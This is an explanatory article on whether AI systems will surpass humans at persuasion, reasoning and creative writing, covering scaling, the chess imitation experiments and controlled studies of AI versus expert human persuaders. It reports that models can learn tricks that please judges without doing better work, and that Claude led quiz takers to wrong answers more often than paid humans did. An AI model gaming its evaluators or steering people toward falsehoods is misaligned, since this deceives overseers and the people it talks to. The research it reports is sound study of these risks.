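# Whether AI systems will surpass humans in persuasion, reasoning and creative writing

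## The three abilities and what it means to surpass humans

A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models with further training, and they can answer questions, argue a case, work through a proof or write a story. Researchers, company heads and forecasters have claimed that such systems, given enough computing power and text, will exceed human ability in persuasion, deductive reasoning and creative writing. Experiments or proofs now support some versions of that claim, while others are still forecasts. Which versions have support depends on what each ability consists of and which humans the system has to surpass.

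### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece, a word or part of a word, that could come next. Given "the capital of France is", an untrained network spreads probability roughly evenly over many thousands of pieces. The training algorithm compares this prediction with the piece that actually follows and adjusts the weights so that "Paris" would have received a slightly higher probability. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the network has picked up grammar, facts, styles and habits of argument, because they all help it predict the next piece. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,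 a review of the science of general-purpose AI, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may well add three more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training turns it into a model that answers. Developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen body of text, such as good replies to requests. They also use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that score well more likely. The score can come from people who rate the outputs, or from a reward model, a second model that predicts how well an output will score. In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without human ratings because a program can check whether an answer or a proof is right. Judging a short story or a sales pitch, however, requires human readers or a model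 of their reactions.

A trained model writes by picking the next piece of text according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely pieces, so a higher temperature gives more varied text. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of the gains since January 2025 to post-training and to this extra computation during use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pretraining.

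Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), says that compute per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Together, these trends have let the compute in the largest training runs grow roughly fourfold a year. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three a year. Multiplying the three factors gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". At that rate, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in three years. Genewein and colleagues call predicting how much ability that increase would add the harder half of the forecast.

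### Persuasion, deduction and creative writing

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, while leaving the choice to them. A volunteer who talks a passer-by into giving to a children's charity is persuading. Someone who mugs the passer-by is coercing, someone who gives an official cash to sign a permit is bribing, and someone who pays for bread is trading. These are not persuasion, because something other than the message gets the other person to act.

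Writers disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which excludes deception. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, includes lying, emotional pressure, misleading selections of true facts, mass campaigns and the slow reshaping of what people want. Linch excludes only unskilled coercion and unskilled financial inducement. The definition affects what would count as evidence that AI has surpassed humans. A system that moved people further than any human could, but did so with invented statistics, would surpass humans at persuasion under Linch's definition but not Simon's. A system could also be unbeatable in a ten-minute honest argument and still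 be unable to build a political movement, which Linch's definition includes. As Linch notes, laboratory results mostly measure how much a person's attitude changes within a single text conversation, which is narrower than either definition.

Deductive reasoning is drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises are true. If every bus on route 9 stops at the hospital, and this bus is on route 9, then this bus stops at the hospital. Someone who expects the next route 9 bus to stop there because they have watched twenty others do so is generalising from examples, which is often sensible but can always turn out wrong. Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound when the premises are also true, so a valid argument can reach a false conclusion if it starts from a false premise. Validity depends only on the argument itself, so a checker can test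 a language model's deductions even though the model's whole training consists of generalising from examples.

Creative writing is composing text that the writer invents and that people read for its own sake, such as a haiku about a power cut. There is no correct answer to score it against. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, had models write haikus, film synopses and very short stories, and used a computer to score how wide a range of meanings each text spanned. This measures one part of creative writing, which psychologists call divergent thinking, the production of many different ideas for an open-ended task. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, place it in the early phase of creative work, before anyone judges whether the ideas are useful.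 A novelist also has to judge ideas, and to keep doing so for the length of a book.

### Which humans, under which conditions

The claim owes much of its prominence to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On 25 October 2023 Altman predicted on the social network X that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before its general intelligence exceeded that of people, and that this might have very strange results. He gave no date and did not specify which humans "superhuman" refers to. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, and Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported it for Fox News the following week. Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional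 takeover. AI could influence people by accident without being good at winning arguments, so a contest between persuaders would not detect that kind of influence.

Whether AI is already superhuman at persuasion depends heavily on which people it is compared with. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes frontier AI systems as already superhuman at persuasion on paper. The main evidence is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), whose experts included professional canvassers and championship debaters. Linch cites the same experiments and hardly disagrees with Tadepalli about the data, but concludes that AI is still within the human range. Linch defines superhuman as meaningfully better, on several important dimensions, than people at the very top, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion. No study has compared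 AI with persuaders at that level.

Other authors have proposed their own bars, and they lie far apart:

- *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult.
- Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* proposes testing a representative sample of adults on the same tasks and then locating the AI within the spread of their scores.
- The "Levels of AGI" scale, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) restates, counts only skilled adults. Its levels begin at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of that group, and the top one requires outperforming every human.
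- Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence at large organisations of people, which can divide up work and check each other's mistakes.

None of these standards compares AI with a person working with an AI system. That comparison may be the most informative in practice, because a novelist or campaign manager in 2026 can use AI as well as compete with it. If an AI beats unaided experts but loses to experts who use AI, the experts still have something to contribute. Another approach is to write down the required feats in advance, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage did in their public bet.

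Choosing a weak opponent has misled researchers before. Much work on game-playing AI in the 2010s scored systems on old Atari video games, with 0% for random play and 100% for a standard human player. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) points out that this player was a beginner. Rainbow, a well-known system, had a median score of about 200% across the games, so it looked twice as good as a human. On the same scale, human world records had a median of about 4,400%. Similarly, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found that popular tests of language understanding favoured systems over people or compared them unfairly. It concluded that there was no real evidence at that date for or against superhuman performance.

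Even a careful average of human scores can mislead if the people tested are unrepresentative. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) objects that human baselines often come from whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students. It proposes rating each task by the share of the world's population, p, that could do it. The difficulty level is −log(p) to a chosen base, so with base 10, a task that one person in a hundred can do is at level 2. An AI's level then shows how rare its ability is among humans, separately for reasoning, knowledge and so on. The weakness is that nobody has tested the world population, so the scale depends partly on a language model's estimates of how everyone else would have done.

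Whether AI surpasses humans also depends on the conditions of the comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues found that coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. Those limits are useful for testing whether the AI argues better, line for line, but not for predicting what will happen when a campaign deploys it, because no campaign would slow its system down. The medium also matters, since a text chat takes away a canvasser's voice and face. So does the number of attempts, because a model can write fifty stories in the time a person takes to write one, and an editor can keep only the best.

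Equal cost is the least stable condition. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. An AI that only matches a human writer at equal cost this year would do the same work for a quarter of the money next year, and could "surpass" the writer by that standard without having improved.

Finally, "better" can mean better on average, better in every case, or preferred by judges. An AI that changes more minds on average may still do worse than a human with a particular listener. Occasional failures are tolerable in persuasion or fiction, but reliability matters much more in a proof, where a single false step can invalidate everything that depends on it. An average also hides the unevenness of current abilities, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as "jagged", with success on hard tests alongside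 failure at some basic tasks. Writing is usually evaluated by blind pairwise comparison, in which a judge picks the better of two texts without knowing who or what wrote them. The result depends on the judge, since a casual reader and a professional editor may well pick differently.

### One word test, several verdicts

The study by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues shows how one system can pass and fail on the same data. They used the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words as different from one another in meaning as possible. A program represents each word as a list of numbers, computed from the company the word keeps in a large body of text, and measures the similarity of every pair. In the version that Zhuo and colleagues spell out, ten words make 45 pairs, and the score is

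100 − 100 × (average similarity of the pairs).

"Rosemary" and "prickle" are far apart and raise the score; "shoes" and "soccer" are close and lower it.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared models with 100,000 people. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored significantly higher than the human average. At its highest temperature setting, its mean score was 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores. GPT-4 therefore surpasses humans if that means doing better than the average person. The researchers also compared a wider set of models, released between January 2023 and June 2025, with the higher-scoring people. The averages of the top half, top quarter and top tenth of people were all higher than any model's score, so none of the models, including GPT-4, surpasses people who are good at the task. This is consistent with GPT-4 beating 72% of people because, if scores follow a bell curve,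 the average of the top half lies near the 79th percentile.

A single list from GPT-4 looks inventive, but its lists resemble one another, which a score for a single list can't reveal. In the main comparison, 70% of GPT-4's lists contained the word "microscope" and 60% contained "elephant", while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. Raising the temperature reduced the repetition and raised the score, so some of the repetition came from the setting.

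The word test is also only an indirect measure of writing ability. People who score high on it tend to do well on other tests of creativity, but this may not hold for a machine that produces words in a different way. In the writing tasks run by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, the human-written texts spanned a wider range of meanings than GPT-4's, even though GPT-4 had beaten the average person on the word test.

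## How training on human text could produce more than human ability

Pretraining adjusts a model to match what people wrote, including their mistakes. A good predictor of beginners' chess games, for example, will predict their blunders. So one might object that such training can't take a model past human ability, because an imitator can at best equal the people it imitates.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turn the objection into a small theorem. Suppose k experts supply the training data, and chance decides which of them answers each question. A model that fits this data perfectly gives every answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. If r₁ is the first expert's average score, r₂ the second's and so on, the model's average score is

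(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / k,

and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. More data or a bigger network would not help, because the model already fits perfectly.

The theorem depends on the assumption that the people who answer each question are chosen at random. On the real internet, chemists write most of the chemistry papers, so people have more influence on the average in the subjects they know best. Zhang and colleagues accept that a model might then beat every expert, but they leave the analysis to later work.

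### Predicting many writers

Training text comes from an enormous number of people, and predicting all of it takes more knowledge than any one of them has. A model needs to know some tax law to predict the next line of a tax ruling, and some knitting to predict the next row of a pattern. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of what AI can do comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that developers' other methods mostly harness the intelligence this produces.

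Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it, so the training task can reward more than human ability. A crime novelist usually knows who the murderer is before writing the last chapter, but a model predicting that chapter has to work it out from the clues. A physicist can copy a measurement from an instrument, while a model would need a good deal of physics to predict the number.

How closely real models approach perfect prediction of text is a separate question. What a model writes also does not always show everything it can do. A model might be able to answer medical questions better than any doctor, but when it continues a confused patient's forum post, the accurate prediction is more confusion. Developers need post-training, or at least a well-chosen prompt, to get an expert answer instead.

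### Cancelling errors

People's mistakes can cancel out if they differ from person to person. Suppose three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 78% of the time, which is the chance that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). With nine such judges, the majority is right 90% of the time, although each judge is still right only 70% of the time.

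Training a language model can produce this kind of vote without anyone organising it. Suppose a chemist, a lawyer and a plumber are always right in their own field and guess among ten possible answers in the other two. On an equal mix of questions, each gets 40% right. For a chemistry question, a model trained on all three experts' answers assigns a probability of (1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or 40%, to the correct answer and a little under 7% to each wrong one. If the model picks answers in proportion to these probabilities, it is right 40% of the time, no better than the experts, as the theorem requires. If its temperature is close to zero, it always picks the most probable answer and is right every time. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

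The gain from majority voting shrinks when people share their errors. Suppose a fifth of the yes-or-no questions contain a misconception that fools everybody, and on the rest each judge is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875). A majority of nine is right just under 80% of the time, compared with 90% if all their errors were independent, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 80%. People who write online have read many of the same textbooks and heard many of the same rumours, so their errors are certainly not all independent. Voting reduces accuracy on questions that most people get wrong. If each judge is independently right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

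### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the voting argument on chess, where a rating system measures skill. They trained small models, with 50 million weights each, on games drawn from an archive of about a billion on the website Lichess, dating from January to October 2023. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in a written record of the moves, without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

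Each model then played 100 games against each of three strength levels of Stockfish, a chess program. A game counted as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. They surpassed their teachers only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. In some positions the gain was more than five percentage points. This fits how weak players tend to lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different positions, the most common move is usually safe.

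The 1500 model did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in the moves its training games contained for any given position. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. This is plausible, and it is what shared errors would produce. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from comparing only three models on positions common enough to appear more than 100 times in a sample of games.

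The experiment refutes the claim that an imitator can never beat everyone it imitates. But a rating of 1500 is far below master level, so the imitator was still nowhere near the best humans. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors gives no evidence that a model could devise solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

The gain from this kind of voting should also vary between the three abilities. Many mistakes in deduction are slips that one person makes and another doesn't, so a majority vote can correct them. Fiction has no correct next sentence for a majority to find, and a model that always chose the most probable one would write a very conventional story. On the word test run by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, raising GPT-4's temperature improved its score, the opposite of what happened in chess.

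### Rewards for outputs that no person wrote

Reinforcement learning doesn't require the model to imitate anyone, because a high score reinforces an output whether or not a human has ever written anything similar. In chess, a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AlphaZero, which used reinforcement learning and played against itself, later far surpassed the strongest earlier programs, as Zhang and colleagues recount.

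Reinforcement learning can improve a model only if the model sometimes produces outputs better than its usual ones, which can then be reinforced. Pretraining makes this likely by giving the model a sensible starting point. The score used to reward outputs must also track what the developer wants. For persuasion, a survey can measure whether a listener's opinion changed. For short stories, the score is limited by how well people judge them, but that limit is probably above human writing ability, since most readers can recognise a better story than they could write. However, a model can also learn tricks that please the judges without improving the story.

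In response to Pachocki's post, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that give some idea of how much reinforcement learning adds to language models. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) compares models' prediction error after pretraining with their scores on an index that combines many capability tests. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical prediction errors but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly equal errors but scored 127 and 149. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137. The models took the tests under different settings, so small gaps mean little, but the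 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is not small on this index.

These scores show that a model can gain a lot of ability without becoming a better predictor of human text, but not that it has surpassed humans at any particular task.

### Breadth, speed and copies

A model that is no better than a person at each attempt can still outdo that person by making more attempts. If one in fifty of its stories is outstanding, a batch of fifty has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of containing at least one. The advantage depends on having a good editor or an automatic check to find it.

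Speed matters in conversation as well. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, at least some of the AI's lead over coached experts came from writing more in the same time. A single model is also trained on text about more subjects than any debater could read about, and a developer can run thousands of copies of it at once.

Copies of one model are less useful for correcting mistakes, because they have the same weights and so tend to share the same misconceptions. A vote among nine copies will remove random slips, but it won't come close to the 90% that nine independent judges reach.

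### Scaling laws

None of these arguments predicts how much ability a given amount of training will produce. The closest thing researchers have is a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. It relates compute to prediction error, which researchers call loss. To calculate the loss, they run the model on text it hasn't seen and average −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a piece that the model thought had a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the sum, and a piece it was certain of adds nothing. A common form of the law is

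L(C) = E + a × C^(−b).

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no amount of training makes text fully predictable. The positive numbers a and b come from fitting the curve to training runs, and b determines how quickly the loss falls toward E as compute grows. The formula assumes that developers increase model size and the amount of text together in a sensible proportion.

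The returns to compute diminish steeply. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the avoidable loss, L − E, and halving it takes about a million times the compute.

A developer can use the law to estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it. Predicting a particular skill from the loss is much harder, partly because loss is an average over all the text, most of which is routine. Whether a story's ending works may depend on a handful of sentences, so a model could get much better at endings with little change in its loss.

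When a task needs many correct steps, a modest gain in accuracy at each step can also look like a sudden leap in the overall success rate. A model that gets each step of a 50-step proof right 95% of the time finishes about 8% of such proofs without an error. At 99% per step, it finishes about 61%.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains why even performance on multiple-choice tests is hard to predict. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30%. It chooses correctly if the three wrong answers get 25%, 25% and 20%, but wrongly if they get 40%, 20% and 10%, even though the loss on the right answer is the same in both cases.

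Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models trained since GPT-3.5. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The link between these losses and the models' abilities is clear only in hindsight. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the post, adds that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that, with the exception of GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to models that reason before answering.

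In 2026 the mismatch between loss and capability reversed. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Radar Digital reports that general measures of capability showed no equivalent acceleration, and researchers don't agree on why. OpenAI measured these losses on a sample of its own program code, so they are an especially poor guide to how well its models write fiction or persuade people.

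### Better algorithms and forecasts from compute

A forecast based on compute alone also misses that the same amount of compute now produces more ability than it used to. Kaplan writes that this kind of improvement, called algorithmic progress, has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had typically guessed too high. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, so Anthropic had not just moved the compute to a later stage of training. A commenter there replied that the largest Claude models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

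Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed of algorithmic progress across the industry. Models soon master most tests, so an old model and a new one rarely have a useful test in common. To compare them, Ho and colleagues gave each model an ability value and each test a difficulty value, choosing the values that best fitted all the known scores together. Two models that took different tests can then be compared through other models that took both. They combined the ability values with data on training compute. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability.

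If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of six each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. Genewein and colleagues assumed a factor of three. If we use six in their calculation, effective compute grows about 22-fold a year instead of 11-fold, and a thousandfold increase takes a little over two years instead of three.

The factor of six is uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the figure for 2023 to 2025 at 16 to 60, based on how much less compute later models needed to match an earlier model. A commenter on the LessWrong version objects that a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive this result. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes almost any successor look efficient. That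 seems a good reason not to use 60 for progress at the frontier.

Some of the gain comes from choosing better human text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, while better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, and they warn that careful selection may matter less for large models. They think better model designs mattered mainly because they made larger training runs possible.

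Compute and algorithms are therefore hard to separate. Many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones, as Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains. Researchers also need compute to find the improvements, because they have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

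(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Under this formula, doubling research compute with the same labour speeds up progress by about 37%. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds a similar link into its forecasts, so a slowdown in compute spending also slows algorithmic progress.

A forecaster who holds algorithms fixed and waits for training runs to reach some number of operations will expect a given ability too late, because better algorithms reduce the compute it requires. A forecaster who instead fits past ability against past compute will count some gains from better algorithms as gains from compute, since both improved over the same years. That forecast could be badly wrong if either compute growth or algorithmic progress slowed down. Adding an estimate of algorithmic progress helps with both problems, but Ho and colleagues'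 sixfold figure describes general ability across many tests. Nobody has shown that the compute needed to change a voter's mind or write a good novel also falls sixfold each year, and finding out would take repeated measurements of those skills.

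## Contests between AI and human persuaders

A survey can measure how much a persuader changes people's minds if researchers also measure how much their answers would have changed anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with a policy on scales from 0 to 100, exchange messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rate their agreement again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic instead. Researchers have now run similar experiments with persuaders ranging from ordinary survey-takers to world champion debaters.

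### Measuring persuasive effect

Suppose people's average rating of rent controls rises from 40 to 56 after they talk to an AI that argues for the policy. The AI may not have caused all of that 16-point rise, because ratings also change when nobody argues. People may think harder about a question the second time they see it, or guess what answer the researchers want. Someone who gave an unusually harsh rating on a whim will probably give a milder one later, so a group chosen for its opposition to a policy tends to drift back towards the middle.

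The control group measures this drift. If people who chatted about something else went from 40 to 43, then 3 of the 16 points would have appeared without any persuasion. The persuasive effect is

(56 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 13 percentage points.

Researchers have to assign participants to groups at random. If people could choose, those who signed up to argue with a chatbot might be more open-minded than those who didn't, which would make the AI look more persuasive than it is.

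The control group also matters in a contest. If human persuaders had moved people from 40 to 51, the AI would lead by 5 points with or without a control group, because subtracting the same 3 points from both results leaves the gap unchanged. But the subtraction would make the AI's effect about 1.6 times as large as the humans' (13 points to 8), rather than about 1.5 times (16 to 11).

Researchers also measure persuasion in different units, so comparing numbers across studies is risky. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a single openly persuasive chat about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. The chat moved people by 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12% of the scale's length. It moved the share of people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage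 points. The second figure is larger partly because anyone who goes from "neutral" to "agree" counts as a full new supporter.

### Earlier contests

Project Debater, a debating system that IBM had been building since 2012, made its public debut on 11 February 2019, when it argued for subsidising preschool against Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes won. There was no control group. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) point out in *An autonomous debating system* that 79% of the audience already supported the subsidy, so Project Debater could win over at most 21%, while Natarajan could win over up to 87%.

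The Project Debater team had crowd workers score opening speeches on 78 topics without knowing who or what had produced them. The system came close to the expert human debaters but scored significantly lower. In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Slonim calls it "somewhat inferior on average" to them. However, the workers judged the quality of the speeches, which doesn't necessarily show whether they would change anyone's mind.

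In *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, Huang and Wang (2023) pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. The AI communicators, which included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, were about as persuasive as human ones overall but less effective at changing what people intended to do. The review appeared less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so it can't have covered much research on modern chatbots.

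When language models persuaded through conversation, results began to favour the AI. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), people debated political topics with either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal data about its opponents, it was more likely than a human debater to increase their agreement with its side. However, the human debaters had no financial incentive to persuade.

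Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) added that incentive in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In their experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human persuader, who earned money whenever the quiz taker chose the assigned answer. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned either the right answer or the wrong one.

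Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader was assigned to argue for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and to 78.0% when a person did. It fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62.4% when a person did.

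But Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank from about 13 points at the start of the quiz to around 4 by the tenth question. Claude lost about one point with each further question, while the humans held steady. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who had confidently rejected one of those arguments followed Claude less often afterwards, but quiz takers with human persuaders showed no such reaction.

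A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders. This comparison is weaker because the humans came from the earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to a human or to DeepSeek. The paper was originally titled *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, and the revised title adds "when". The human persuaders typed only about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, so the financial incentive may not have motivated them much.

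By then, AI and human persuaders were still nearly tied on average across all direct comparisons. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including GPT-4's debates and the quiz. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread.

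That average combines very different contests. Seven of its twelve comparisons tested a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Chance explains only about a quarter of the variation between the results. Hölbling and colleagues could not find a single factor that explained the rest, which is unsurprising with only twelve results. The average is therefore weak evidence of how a newer model would do in conversation, and no evidence of how it would do against people who persuade for a living.

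### Five groups of human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues set out to find stronger human opponents. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments totaling 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They published their plans for each experiment before collecting data, which limited their freedom to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

In the three experiments on political attitudes, the persuaders argued for one of ten UK policy positions. A program randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or the control conversation. Participants did not know whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini instructed to lead with information, a strategy that earlier research had found most effective.

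The researchers began with 132 laypeople from the survey platform Prolific. To find more talented persuaders, they ran a separate four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed across 9,475 conversations. They invited roughly the top tenth, and 87 took part in the main experiment.

The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and eleven continental champions. They chose by vote which policies to argue for. The 19 professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

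The table gives the effects and AI's leads in percentage points. The lead for coached debaters compares them with the AI models in the same experiment, while the other leads come from an analysis that pools all three experiments.

| Human persuaders | Pay and prizes | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
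| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, and prizes of £250 to £1,000 for the top four | 4 days' notice and about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, and the same prizes | 21 days' notice, 8 paid hours of research and about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation, and the same prizes | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
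| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour and the same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Persuaders' pay per conversation depended on how effective they were compared with the AI. Someone who matched it would earn £15, and someone half as effective would earn £7.50.

All five leads are too large to be explained by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the lead over elite debaters runs from 3.1 to 6.1 points. AI led on all ten policies, by about 3 to 10 points, and in 45 of the 49 subgroups of participants examined. Its lead was about 9 points among people who initially disagreed with the policy more than most, and about 4 among those who were already fairly favourable, presumably because people who already agree have less room to increase their support.

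Talent and training helped the human persuaders somewhat. The tournament winners were about 2.5 points more persuasive than random laypeople, and the debaters were about one point more persuasive than the winners. The canvassers did slightly worse than the winners despite their experience and much higher pay, but that difference could be due to chance.

Some rules of the contest put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep people from pasting in AI-written text, but this also kept them from pasting in answers they had prepared. Nor could human persuaders type while waiting for a reply. A fundraiser who works by text message can normally do both. The AI also had instructions based on earlier measurements of what changes people's minds, whereas the debaters received no feedback on their persuasiveness until the coaching began.

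### Coaching the debaters

People have improved at board games by studying an AI that beats them. To test whether this would also work for persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 returning debaters a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could chat with the AI and read its instructions. They could also review their old conversations, see how much each one had changed the other person's view, and ask what the AI would have written at any point.

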